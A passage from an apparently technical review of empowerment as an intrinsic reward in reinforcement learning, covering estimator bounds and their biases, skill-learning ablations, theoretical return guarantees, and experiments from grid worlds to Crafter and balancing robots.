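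Adapting a result of Gregor and colleagues, Ji and colleagues also prove that in an idealized version of the skill training, effective empowerment from a fixed starting state never falls from one round to the next. Each round starts with a decoder that matches the current skills exactly, so the bound equals the true mutual information. Improving the policy against this decoder cannot lower the bound. Refitting the decoder to the new skills cannot lower it either, and makes it equal to their mutual information. The proof requires a perfect decoder and exact policy improvement, and they state that neither holds for the neural networks they train.

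## What the bounds reward when they depart from empowerment

The gap between a learned lower bound and true empowerment varies across states and skills. This variation affects behaviour because an agent choosing between states or skills responds only to differences in reward, so a constant gap would not change its choices. The gap tends to be small where the decoder has been trained and large where it hasn't. It also depends on randomness in the environment, the number of labels, and which details of the outcome the decoder receives as input. An agent trained on the estimate goes wherever the estimate is high, whether because empowerment is high or because the gap is small.

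### New states cost reward

With four equally likely skills, the agent receives a reward of 2 bits when the decoder identifies the skill from the outcome with certainty, and 0 when the decoder assigns all four skills equal probability. If the decoder favours the wrong skill and assigns the right one a probability of only 0.1, the reward is 2 + log₂ 0.1 = −1.3 bits. The decoder has not trained on newly discovered states, so the reward there is low and the policy learns to avoid them.

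Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, point out that the reward treats two kinds of uncertainty alike. If two skills end in the same places, only a change in the policy can help. If the decoder has seen too few examples, the agent only has to go back for more. To separate the two, they train several decoders and pay the agent a bonus when the decoders disagree:

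bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose two decoders each split their probability evenly between skills 1 and 2. The entropy of their average prediction and the average of their entropies are then both 1 bit, so their difference, the bonus, is 0. If instead one decoder puts all its probability on skill 1 and the other puts all of its on skill 2, the average prediction is still an even split, but each decoder's entropy is 0, so the bonus is 1 bit. The bonus shrinks as the decoders are trained on more examples and their predictions converge.

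In a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, Strouse and colleagues gave agents 128 skill labels and 20 steps per skill. Without the disagreement bonus, agents never learned more than 30 skills, or 4.9 bits, and barely left the first room. The bonus roughly tripled the number of skills, and the best runs learned about 90, or 6.5 bits. A simpler bonus for ending in rarely visited cells worked about as well in this grid. Counting visits is impractical in Atari games played from pixels, so there they compared their bonus with random network distillation, the novelty reward described earlier. Across 57 games, the disagreement bonus increased the number of skills, while the novelty reward had little effect when small and was harmful when larger.

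A weakness of disagreement as a reward is that all the skills share the same bonus. According to *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023), the first skills to reach a new region use up the bonus there, so most of the others gain nothing from it and stay where they were.

Božić and colleagues doubt that the original reward is at fault. They argue that an agent that maximises empowerment should prefer states where it knows its own influence and be neutral about states it has never seen, so a reward of log N for known states and 0 for new ones is right. But the reward in a new state is 0 only if the decoder treats all skills as equally likely there. If the decoder is confidently wrong, the reward is negative. The argument also fits effective empowerment better than potential empowerment, which depends on the best skills the agent could have rather than the ones its decoder already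 recognises.

Ji and colleagues faced the same conflict in SEE, where the correction that makes the score a bound also discourages exploration. Agents in Craftax-Classic completed more than 9 of the game's 22 achievements with no correction, 7 or 8 under the usual schedule, and far fewer with the correction at full strength throughout training. In the robot tasks, the choice made little difference.

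### Random environments

The label-free version of Variational Intrinsic Control treats the whole path, with all its states and actions, as the agent's choice. Kwon splits the information between a path and its final state s_f into two sums over the steps:

Σ log [ p(aₜ | past, s_f) / p(aₜ | past) ] + Σ log [ p(sₜ₊₁ | past, aₜ, s_f) / p(sₜ₊₁ | past, aₜ) ]

The first sum covers the agent's actions and the second covers the environment's responses, but the algorithm's reward contains only the first. This omits nothing in a deterministic environment, where every probability in the second sum is 1. But suppose the only way to a distant room is a slippery crossing that succeeds half the time. If the agent ended up in the room, the crossing must have succeeded, so the second sum contributes log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit, which the reward leaves out. With five such crossings on the way, it leaves out 5 bits.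 The omission grows with the length of the path, so the reward for reaching distant places is too low compared with nearby ones.

Kwon tested this in a 15 by 15 grid with 35 rooms and random movement. The original algorithm did not learn to reach the far rooms. Kwon's remedy is to learn the second sum too, using one model that predicts the next state from the past and another that also receives the final state. One version requires knowing the number of states. The other adds a little Gaussian noise to the states so that a mixture of Gaussians can fit them, and it reached every room. Neither version gives a lower bound any more, though the estimates approach the true value as the models improve.

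The true value here, however, reflects chance as well as control. A path always determines its own final state, so the information between them is the entropy of the final state. If an agent has only one possible action, after which a coin toss pushes it left or right, the full formula gives 1 bit, all of it from the second sum, even though the agent controls nothing. The original reward correctly gives 0. Kwon's remedy therefore stops giving the agent too little reward for reaching difficult destinations, but starts rewarding it for luck, much as process empowerment does.

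The correction did improve behaviour when Kwon added a task reward of 100 for one special room, 1 for any other room and −0.1 per step. The corrected agent learned the best strategy, which was to head for the special room and enter the nearest ordinary one if bad luck put the special room out of reach. The original algorithm learned a worse strategy. Drawing a label at the start avoids both errors, because the label can't encode the result of the coin toss.

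### Ceilings

An agent with K skills can earn a reward of at most log₂ K bits. If the agent has 50 skills, a state with 60 reachable outcomes and one with 6,000 can both score 5.6 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second.

The contrastive estimator InfoNCE adds its own ceiling, the logarithm of the number of candidates among which the network looks for the true match. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that it also falls short well below that ceiling. If the true information is I bits and there are K candidates, the estimate is at most

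I − log₂ ( 1 + (2^I − 1)/K )

When the true information is 2 bits, the limit is 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64, below the simple ceilings of 2 and 6 bits. With the 1,024 candidates that SEE uses, the estimate can be almost exact when the true value is 2 bits, but it is at most 9 bits when the true value is 10. The error therefore shrinks the differences between high values, the range that an agent seeking empowerment tries to reach.

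Ryu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the network learning how candidates' scores compare but not their absolute level, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor does not change which candidate looks best. Their remedy, called an anchor, is to include rounds in which no candidate is the true match and give the network the option to answer "none". This determines the absolute level, so one can compute mutual information directly from the scores. In their comparisons, the anchor gave the most accurate estimates, though with an imperfect network they can be too high or too low. It did not make the learned representations more useful for later tasks.

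Some older estimators have no such ceiling, but Poole and colleagues found that these estimators' results vary widely from sample to sample when the information is large. They propose a family of bounds between these extremes, with a ceiling of log₂(K/α). With K = 256 samples, α = 1 gives InfoNCE and its 8-bit ceiling, while α = 0.01 raises the ceiling to 14.6 bits but increases the variance.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) shows both failures. It adapts several existing estimators to recorded data from a simulated ant in a maze. An estimator with a fixed set of K skills returned its maximum value, log K, almost everywhere, which gave a nearly flat map. A contrastive estimator with eight candidates could return at most 3 bits and also failed to produce a useful map. Another estimator, which used the bound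 behind MINE, returned values with practically no limit.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a more general limit. It applies to any procedure that takes N samples and, whatever the distribution, returns a number below the true mutual information 99% of the time. At least 96% of the time, such a procedure returns no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million.

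This is because a sample gives little information about how many outcomes it missed. A thousand draws from a million equally likely outcomes contain no repeats about 61% of the time, so a thousand different outcomes could easily come from a million possibilities, which is 20 bits, or from vastly more. A cautious procedure has to allow for the smaller number.

This limit does not currently constrain skill learning, because estimates are around 10 bits or below and the other ceilings are reached first. The theorem also assumes that nothing is known about either variable, whereas an agent draws its own labels and knows their entropy exactly. It only has to estimate how uncertain the label remains once the outcome is known. McAllester and Stratos show that estimates of this kind, which bound an entropy from above, do not have the same limit. For example, if a decoder correctly recovered 50-bit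 labels in each of a thousand fresh trials, that would be good evidence of well over 27 bits.

### A millimetre counts as much as ten metres

If each of two skills always ends at its own fixed point, and the decoder's input is precise enough to distinguish the two points, the reward is 1 bit whether the points are ten metres or one millimetre apart.

Garg and colleagues calculate the mutual information when the environment and skills are deterministic and the later state is sampled at a random time with discount factor γ. For K skills, it is γ log₂ K whenever no two skills pass through the same state after the start, however close together they stay. The factor γ appears because the sampled state is sometimes the starting state, which carries no information about the skill. With 50 skills and γ = 0.99, the mutual information is 5.59 bits at both a junction and a dead end, as long as the dead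 end has room for 50 slightly different paths.

This also accounts for the half-cheetah's fixed poses, described earlier. Božić and colleagues note that the robot has 17 state variables and can change them without going anywhere. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, and skills that make it fall immediately end in similar states, so it had to learn to balance before its skills could be distinguished. This termination rule is why the same objective produced useful-looking behaviour on the hopper but not on the half-cheetah.

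Noise restores a sense of scale. Suppose two equally likely skills lead to two points, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ blurs the outcome. The information about which skill the agent followed then depends on the distance between the points, measured in units of σ:

| Distance between outcomes | Information about the skill |
|---|---|
| 0.1 σ | 0.002 bits |
| 1 σ | 0.16 bits |
| 2 σ | 0.49 bits |
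| 4 σ | 0.91 bits |
| 10 σ | 1.00 bits |

If σ is half a metre, skills that end a millimetre apart earn almost nothing, and skills that end two metres apart earn 0.91 bits. The reward levels off beyond a few σ, so ten metres and a hundred metres both earn 1 bit. Noise therefore gives the agent a reason to separate its skills clearly and to fit more such skills into the space it can reach, but not to travel as far as possible, which METRA rewards.

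Garg and colleagues put the noise in the actions. Their method learns only from recorded transitions. It trains models to predict where each skill would lead, trains the skills to be distinguishable under those models, and estimates empowerment from the result. Every action, on a scale from −1 to 1, has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which spreads each skill's future states around its path. Skills that stay close together therefore overlap and score lower.

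They also varied the noise from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that the estimate in the ant maze hardly changed. This is surprising if the noise sets the scale, since weaker noise should push every state towards 5.59 bits. One possible reason is that their model also blurs each skill's future by representing it as a Gaussian of fixed width in a learned space. That width may matter more than the noise in the actions.

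SEE instead adds the noise to the decoder's training data. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the two ant tasks and 0.01 in BuilderBench, where a robot gripper moves blocks. SEE adds no noise in Craftax-Classic. The policies still see the exact state, and their rewards are also computed from exact states.

### What happened when SEE changed

Ji and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SEE one at a time. Several changes brought the objective closer to the definition of empowerment, or could only have tightened the bound, but made the behaviour worse.

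SEE's decoder can compare a later state either with the state where the skill began (the conditional version, which matches the definition of empowerment) or with any earlier state on the skill's path (the joint version). The better choice depended on the task:

| Task and measured variables | Conditional version | Joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Ant: all 42 state variables | High estimates, but the ant hardly moves | Ant walks to the centre of the arena |
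| AntSoccer: the ball's position | Ant approaches the ball | Ant approaches the ball, and skills kick it farther |
| BuilderBench: positions of three blocks | Gripper reaches the blocks | About the same |
| Craftax-Classic: 12 inventory entries | Best of the versions tested | Estimate collapses, though achievements stay high |

In the first task, the conditional decoder and the skills came to rely on tiny perturbations in the 42 variables. This is harder with fewer variables. An inventory allows almost no tiny perturbations, since items such as wood are counted in whole pieces, which may be why the conditional version avoided this problem in Craftax-Classic even without noise.

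SEE scores a label by the change in the learned representation φ between two states, so skills are distinguishable only if they move φ in different directions. Ji and colleagues also tried replacing this difference with a general function of both states. The new decoder could represent everything the old one could and more, so the best bound it could reach for given skills was at least as high. In Ant, the estimates rose, but training became less stable and the skills moved the ant a shorter distance. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training, compared with 539 for the standard version, and individual skills barely moved it. The restriction on the decoder had helped define which outcomes counted as different.

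The third experiment trained the two policies in separate episodes, both from the usual starting point, so the agent no longer practised skills in the places the potential policy reached. It still learned sensible skills near the start, but its potential policy did not reach the centre of the arena in Ant and did not reliably reach the blocks. The agent had to extrapolate the value of skills to places where it had never tried them, and in this experiment those estimates guided the potential policy poorly.

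### Which variables count

The two ant tasks use the same robot in the same arena with a ball. The agent goes to the middle of the arena, away from the walls, when the decoder uses all 42 variables, and to the ball when the decoder uses only the ball's position. The policies receive the full state in both tasks, so where the agent goes depends on which variables the designer picks for the decoder.

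In Craftax-Classic, where the full observation has 1,345 numbers, Ji and colleagues deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst. An agent with full control over its health can lower it as well as raise it, so including health would have rewarded skills that get the agent hurt.

Units matter for a similar reason. SEE adds the same amount of noise to every variable the decoder receives. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of 0.2 radians in a joint angle is as easy to detect as a difference of 0.2 metres in position. If positions were recorded in centimetres and the noise stayed the same, the decoder could detect differences in position a hundred times smaller.

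These choices weaken the claim that empowerment needs no task, because they specify which part of the state matters. Counting only the ball's position is much less specific than rewarding goals, and the agent still has to discover how to walk, approach the ball and kick it in different directions, but the choice does direct learning toward the ball. Choosing the inventory similarly directs learning toward items, in a game where much of the progress comes from collecting and making things.

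### When the estimate goes up

If a valid bound, averaged over enough fresh samples, is 4 bits, the agent's choice of label leaves at least 4 bits of information in the measured variables. Because nothing else influenced that choice, this is real influence. A rise from 3 bits to 4 is harder to interpret. The decoder may have improved while the agent behaved the same way. The skills may have become easier to tell apart, either because their effects grew or because they came to differ in tiny details. Or the agent may have moved to a state where its skills work better, which is the change that a potential policy should produce.

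A low estimate also does not always mean that the agent has few options. When Garg and colleagues tied their skills more tightly to the recorded behaviour, the map for the ant and ball showed a low at the ball, where it had previously shown a peak. The ant still had as many options there as before, but the recordings near the ball were mostly of dribbling, so the constrained skills all dribbled and the decoder could not tell them apart.

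For these reasons Ji and colleagues also track quantities that do not come from the decoder, such as the distance to the ball or the number of achievements. In Ant, the average estimate rose during training for every version of SEE, but only the standard version brought the ant to the centre. In Craftax-Classic, the joint version's estimate collapsed while its agents kept completing achievements. Ji and colleagues also warn against comparing the sizes of estimates between versions, because each version measures something slightly different. A comparison between two states is more reliable if the same decoder and skills produced both estimates and the agent has practised those skills in both states.

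## Which states score high, and whether that helps with later tasks

Designers who train an agent on empowerment alone usually expect to give it a task later. In 2013, Salge and colleagues proposed the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", which holds that empowerment, without reference to any task, produces behaviour that is useful for many goals. They compare empowerment to a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They note as an exception that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to the state someone wants it to reach if that state has low empowerment.

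The exception applies to an agent that keeps maximizing empowerment after the task arrives. In a more plausible version of the hypothesis, the agent first moves to a state with high empowerment, then switches to pursuing the task once it arrives. Whether this helps depends on which states score high and whether tasks tend to reward the options available there.

### The radius of the reachable set

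In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues describe high-scoring states with a picture. Draw a triangle whose corners stand for three places where the agent might end up. Each point in the triangle is a probability distribution over the three places. At a corner, the agent is certain to end up in that place, and in the middle all three are equally likely. Following a policy from a given starting state produces one such point, the policy's state occupancy:

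p(s₊ = s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

A policy's occupancy of state s is the probability that the agent is in s at the random stopping time described earlier. The occupancies of all possible policies fill a flat-sided shape. If the agent can go to any of the three places with certainty, and we ignore the time spent at the start, this shape is the whole triangle of probability distributions over those places. If each attempt reaches its target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two places with probability 7/60, the shape is a smaller triangle with the same centre.

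Now pick one point q as a forecast of where the agent will end up, made without knowing which policy it will follow. The forecast will be worse for some policies than for others, and the KL divergence D(p‖q) measures how bad it is for a policy with occupancy p. The best forecast is the one whose worst case is least bad. Ji and colleagues prove that this worst case equals potential empowerment:

E_pot(s) = min over q of max over reachable p of D(p‖q)

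This quantity is the *KL radius* of the reachable set. The theorem extends a 2022 result on skill learning and uses a standard identity for channel capacity. For the whole triangle, the best forecast is the middle, and each corner is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits away. For the smaller triangle, the radius is 0.57 bits.

The best forecast is not always the average of the extremes. In the earlier lamp example, button A always turns the lamp green and button B turns it green half the time. The average forecast, 75% green, is 0.42 bits from A's distribution and 0.21 bits from B's. The best forecast, 80% green, is 0.32 bits from both, which is the channel's capacity. It is also the overall chance of green when the agent presses A 60% of the time, which is the best source distribution.

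At the optimum, every skill the agent uses lies at a corner of the shape, and all of them are equally far from the centre. A skill that mixed two others would be easier to predict, so it would carry less information. The lamp also illustrates a problem that Ji and colleagues prove for skill learning with a fixed, finite set of labels. Two equally likely labels convey slightly less information than the lamp's capacity allows. A continuous label can reach that capacity because the agent can assign 60% of the label's range to button A.

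In the theorem, the centre q is a forecast, and the radius measures how different the agent's possible futures are, wherever the agent is on the map. The theorem therefore does not support Ji and colleagues' reading that high-empowerment states are central. On an open 5 by 5 grid, the highest-scoring state was also the physical centre, but adding walls or a key can change that.

### Doorways, keys and junctions

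Ji and colleagues also express empowerment as a saving in attempts. Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from s, draws a skill at random, and follows it until a random stopping time. Let N(s₊) be the average number of attempts it needs before one ends in s₊, and N(s₊|z) the average if it uses skill z every time. An outcome with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so

E_eff(π, s) = average of [ log N(s₊) − log N(s₊|z) ]

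and potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills achieves. At a junction of four corridors, suppose each of four skills always ends in its own corridor. A randomly drawn skill takes four attempts on average to end in a particular corridor, while the right skill takes one. The saving is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits.

This hitting-time result only rearranges the definition of mutual information, so it does not prove that any particular kind of state scores high, but it does suggest why doorways might. An agent deep inside one half of a divided room must take much the same route to every destination in the other half, so its position along the way is little indication of which one it chose. From the doorway, skills for the two halves lead to different states immediately, and committing to one of them saves a lot of time.

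Ji and colleagues tested this on 8 by 8 grids with a wall across the middle. With the door in the centre of the wall, the door scored highest even at γ = 0.5, where the average horizon is one step. With the door in a corner, the highest scores were in the middle of each half at γ = 0.5, but at the door at γ = 0.95, where the average horizon is 19 steps. The random stopping time matters here because it still counts futures that separate early, which a long fixed horizon does not.

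In a variant of the measure, the agent draws a new skill each time the last one stops, and the score is how much the first skill affects everything afterwards. This variant gave nearly the same maps. Its saving in travel time is a reduction in *temporal distance*, a measure of travel time that remains well defined in continuous spaces, where an agent almost never reaches one exact state.

The key world shows that the best state can depend on more than position. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in the middle of a 5 by 5 grid. A key lies at the top, and the agent cannot enter certain areas of the grid without it. An agent trained on potential empowerment walked up the hallway, picked up the key and returned to the middle of the grid, although it received no reward for picking up the key. The middle scores lower without the key because the agent can reach fewer places from there.

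These calculations relied on complete knowledge of each grid's rules but were still approximate. A 5 by 5 grid with five actions has 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, ways of assigning one action to each cell. Instead of considering them all, Ji and colleagues drew 500 random reward functions for each starting state, found the best policy for each function, and used those policies as candidate skills. This gives a lower bound on empowerment.

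Garg and colleagues estimated empowerment from recordings of continuous simulations and found similar patterns. For an ant-shaped robot in a maze, the estimate peaked at the two corridor junctions and fell off in dead ends. In another maze, it collapsed at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. For a robot arm moving a block, it rose as the gripper approached and grasped the block, fell while the arm carried it, and rose again as the arm put it down. They attribute the dip to the arm having fewer options while the gripper must stay closed. Nobody can compute the true values for these simulations, so the evidence for the estimates is that they look reasonable.

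### A guaranteed return

The second half of the hypothesis needs a link between bits and reward. Ji and colleagues prove one for worlds with a finite number of states. The agent stands in state s with a set of skills it has already learned. Someone then draws a reward for each state independently from a bell curve with mean 0. The agent learns what the rewards are and picks the skill with the highest expected reward at the random stopping time. Let J be the value of that best skill, averaged over many draws of the rewards. Then

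J ≥ I / ( c √(2π) )

where I is the mutual information between skill and outcome, in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats), and c is the largest value of ln(1+x)/√x, about 0.8. The guarantee is therefore about half of I. An agent with no choice of outcome expects 0, since the rewards average 0, so J measures what the agent gains by being able to choose.

The proof first compares one skill with the average behaviour of all the skills. For any given rewards, the best skill does at least as well as the better of those two. Averaged over rewards, the better of the two earns 1/√(2π) times the size of the gap between their occupancies. The second step shows that the mutual information is at most c times the typical size of these gaps, and combining the two steps gives the bound.

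The bound holds for any set of skills, so maximizing effective empowerment from a state raises the guarantee there. Moving to a state with higher potential empowerment raises the maximum that guarantee can reach. A hiker who does not yet know which valley the job is in therefore has a reason to wait at the top of the hill.

The guarantee can be far below the actual return. In a world with N states, each state's reward has variance N, a scale Ji and colleagues chose so that splitting a state into two identical halves changes nothing. If the agent can reach eight outcomes with certainty, again leaving aside the start, the guarantee is 1.03, but the best of the eight earns 4.03 on average. The proof uses only one comparison at a time, so the guarantee reflects little of the benefit of having many options. Ji and colleagues found that the bound was looser with more outcomes and tighter with more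 reliable actions.

### High empowerment with little to gain

A higher guarantee does not always mean a higher return. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two certain outcomes to one with three less reliable outcomes, using the probabilities of the smaller triangle above:

| Options | Mutual information | Guaranteed return | Actual return of the best skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, always reached | 1.00 bits | 0.34 | 0.80 |
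| Three outcomes, each reached 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.20 | 0.95 |

An agent maximizing empowerment would choose the first state, although the second gives a better return. A third option raises the chance that at least one outcome gives a high reward, and this increases the return by more than the loss of reliability reduces it. The loss of reliability has a larger effect on mutual information.

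This comparison depends on the size of the rewards. By the rule above, rewards have variance 2 in the two-outcome world and 3 in the three-outcome world. If both had variance 1, the two-outcome state would be slightly better, at 0.56 to 0.55. But the conclusion still holds with a small change to the example. If the three outcomes were 80% reliable and both variances were 1, the three-outcome state would be better, at 0.59 to 0.56, and its mutual information would be 0.66 bits, still well below 1.

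In continuous worlds, an agent can have high empowerment and still gain almost nothing from choosing among its skills. Suppose an agent has a million skills, each ending at its own exact point, and all the points lie within a millimetre of a common centre. With γ = 0.99, its empowerment is at least 0.99 × log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.7 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the expected returns of any two skills differ by less than 0.002. Adding more skills in the same region raises empowerment without limit, but the difference in returns stays below 0.002. By contrast, two skills that end ten metres apart provide only 0.99 bits, but their returns can differ by 9.9.

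This result requires smooth rewards. Whether a key turns in a lock can depend on less than a millimetre, and in such cases fine control would be useful. The designer can also add noise, as earlier sections described, so that tiny differences stop counting, but must then decide in advance how large a difference matters.

The third limit concerns the assumption that rewards do not favour particular states. Suppose the agent can choose among 64 destinations, and every task gives the same reward at all of them. Its empowerment is nearly 6 bits, but its choice does not affect its reward. In general, Ji and colleagues show that the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards in the direction where they vary least. If tasks never produce some pattern of rewards, that standard deviation is zero and the guarantee disappears. For example, a robot might have precise control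 of its fingers while the reward in every task depends only on where it stands.

Real tasks are rarely spread evenly over all possible states, so this limit probably matters most in practice. Without the guarantee, the return is not necessarily low, since the skills may still happen to affect what the tasks reward, but empowerment alone gives no reason to expect that they will. Ji and colleagues call their work a partial answer to the hypothesis of Salge and colleagues.

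The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the rewards and already has its skills, whereas most experiments measure how quickly an agent learns a new task by trial and error.

### Pre-training a policy on empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested empowerment as a pre-training objective in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They first trained a policy in a grid world with empowerment as its only reward. They then trained the same network with a reward for reaching a goal cell, and compared it with networks that learned the goal from scratch.

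Their pre-training reward combines many horizons:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λ E₂(s) + λ² E₃(s) + …

where Eₙ is n-step empowerment and λ = 0.95. Episodes lasted 32 steps. At a 32-step horizon alone, nearly every cell scored the same. In the sum, 32-step empowerment gets about a fifth of the weight of one-step empowerment, so shorter horizons still distinguish the cells.

For two of the learning algorithms, Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned each pre-trained policy separately on every possible goal. This took 835 runs per algorithm, which with five random seeds comes to 167 goals. Two others, PPO and DQN, learned from images, with a new random goal in each episode. The benefit depended on the algorithm:

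| Learning algorithm | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic method that reinforces actions after good episodes | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline that reduces noise in the updates | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic, which also learns to predict future reward | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO, a widely used refinement of actor-critic | No clear difference |
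| DQN, which learns the value of each action | Somewhat faster learning and a better final result |

Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less noisy, so it helps less with algorithms that already reduce noise in other ways. They did not test this explanation separately.

They also varied what the agent learned before the goal appeared. One policy moved towards high-scoring cells. Another imitated the source distribution used to measure empowerment in each cell, without heading for any particular place. Both helped REINFORCE, but the first helped more. Policies trained on a single fixed horizon helped less when that horizon was very short or very long. The discounted sum did well without requiring a choice of horizon, and changing λ made little difference. REINFORCE also learned faster after pre-training in a grid where the environment pushed the agent sideways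 20% of the time.

Pre-training caused the faster learning, since it was the only planned difference between the groups. The comparison does not isolate the effect of empowerment, however, because any practice in the same grid could have produced some of the gain. For REINFORCE and actor-critic, pre-training took 16 million steps, as many as fine-tuning, and the networks that started from scratch had no equivalent practice. Schneider and colleagues did not compare it with another form of pre-training, such as a reward for visiting new cells, or with a policy that walks to the middle of the grid.

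The tasks were also close to the theorem's favourable case, because every cell served as the goal equally often. An agent that heads for a well-connected cell then has, on average, a shorter journey to a random goal. A test with most goals in dead ends would better show how far the benefit extends. The grids were small enough for Schneider and colleagues to compute empowerment for every state before training, so the experiment did not depend on learned estimates. They leave larger worlds to future work.

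### Exploring with estimates from recorded data

Garg and colleagues instead gave their agents a task from the start, but rewarded them only for reaching the goal, so the agents first had to find it. The researchers used empowerment in the hope that states with many possible outcomes would be good places to explore from.

Adding empowerment to the reward could backfire, because the agent might stay in a high-scoring state and never reach the goal. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a network B(s,a) to predict the highest empowerment estimate anywhere on the path that contains state s and action a, whether earlier or later. An agent that has passed through a junction keeps the credit after leaving it. The policy then maximized

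f(s,a,g) + β B(s,a) + a bonus for varied actions

where f scores how well an action leads to goal g, and β sets the strength of the empowerment bonus. The bonus shrank steadily and reached zero halfway through training, so it could guide early exploration without affecting the agent's final aims.

Garg and colleagues tested this on four tasks from OGBench, a benchmark that provides recorded data for goal-reaching problems. In the first two, an ant had to reach 25 places in a maze and a point had to reach 41 places in a maze with teleporters. In the others, an ant had to push a ball to eight places and a robot arm had to move a cube to 30 places. Each task had two or three sets of recordings, and they ran each of the nine combinations with five random seeds. Adding the empowerment bonus to the basic agent improved results in five combinations and made little difference in the other four. The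 bonus also helped in several cases when they added it to random network distillation, the novelty reward described earlier, or to a method that learns skills from the recordings.

This is also evidence that the bonus has an effect, since the agents differed in nothing else. But the comparison somewhat favours the bonus, because Garg and colleagues tried three values of β for each combination and reported the best, while the basic agent had no such setting to adjust. On the cube task, the smallest value helped only slightly. With five seeds, some of the differences could also be due to chance, though five improvements and no clear losses would be surprising if the bonus did nothing.

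The maps are not a reliable guide to whether the bonus helps with a task. In soccer, the bonus made little difference with either set of recordings, even though the estimate had a clear peak around the ball and the ant had to reach the ball before it could do anything else. One possible reason is that finding the ball was not the hard part, since the ant started about three units away from it and both agents also learned from recordings of ants with the ball.

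### People and agents playing Crafter

The evidence from people is weaker on this question because nobody assigned them different levels of empowerment. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* analysed 24 adults and 26 children, aged at least eight, who each played Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a short video about the controls but had no assigned goal and saw no score. Players with higher empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools. The same was true of players who visited a wider variety of states, but not of players who gained more information per step.

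The researchers computed one-step empowerment from each player's own experience. They counted what had followed each action in each state, treated untried actions as having unpredictable results, and added up the values of all states. The total therefore rises as a player explores, even if the player doesn't prefer states that offer more control. A state contributes 2 bits if the player has found four actions there with four different, reliable results. A player who finds four such actions in each of 50 states scores 100 bits, and one who does so in 10 states scores 20.

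The two measures also overlap. A state in this analysis consists of what the player is facing, the contents of the inventory and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. Achievements mark changes that players can make to the game world, and many involve getting or making an item. Practice with a similar game could also raise both scores, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. So the correlation fits the idea that seeking control helps people explore, but it would also arise if good players did more in the game.

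None of the study's artificial agents was rewarded for empowerment during training. One was rewarded for entering unfamiliar territory, and another for achievements and health. The two had about the same empowerment, but the second did better on most measures of exploration.

Stronger evidence would come from the choices people make when they have several options. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues in which people played a game of combining objects to make new ones. The study measured whether players made objects that would be useful for creating others later. This comes closer to measuring a preference for options than a whole-session total does, although the researchers still inferred the motive from the choices.

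Yiu and colleagues also suggest that empowerment could help with later tasks through what the agent learns, even if the agent does not end up in a better state. They argue that a better causal model is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment. For example, a child who finds that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use a stick to pull a toy within reach. In reinforcement learning, however, the state usually describes the environment and not the agent's model of it, so an agent rewarded for reaching high-empowerment states gets no direct reward for learning how the stick works.

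## How agents behave when empowerment is their only reward

An agent whose only reward is empowerment has no task, so researchers can only watch where it goes and what it does. Until 2026 they mostly used small simulated machines, small mazes, and block worlds of fewer than 200 cells. Many results are demonstrations with no other agent for comparison, often a plot or a few still images from one run.

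### Pendulums, bicycles and walking robots

Jung and colleagues ran three balancing tasks in which the agent knew the equations of motion. At each step, the agent estimated the empowerment of every state it could reach with one action, then took the action that led to the highest estimate. It computed these estimates using the sampled version of Blahut–Arimoto described earlier, with a little noise added to the motion.

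The first machine was a pendulum hanging from a motor too weak to lift it in one go, so it can only get up by swinging back and forth to build up speed. Looking three actions ahead, over 125 possible sequences, the agent swung the pendulum up and kept it there for the rest of a 20-second run. Jung and colleagues then calculated the optimal controller for getting the pendulum upright as quickly as possible. The empowerment agent had not been given that goal, but it moved the pendulum in nearly the same way.

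The second was a bicycle moving at constant speed, whose rider could shift sideways or turn the handlebar. The bicycle falls if it leans more than 12 degrees. Jung and colleagues started it at leans of up to 10 degrees either way, and it was often already tipping further. With a three-action horizon, the agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts. In many of the cases where it failed, no rider could have prevented the fall.

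The third was the acrobot, a two-part arm that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has a motor only at the hips. With a five-action horizon, the agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there. The designers contributed more to this result than to the other two. The motor's basic actions were full force in either direction, which cannot hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, a conventional balancing controller built for that position. The controller does not work far from the handstand, so the agent still had to find its own way up.

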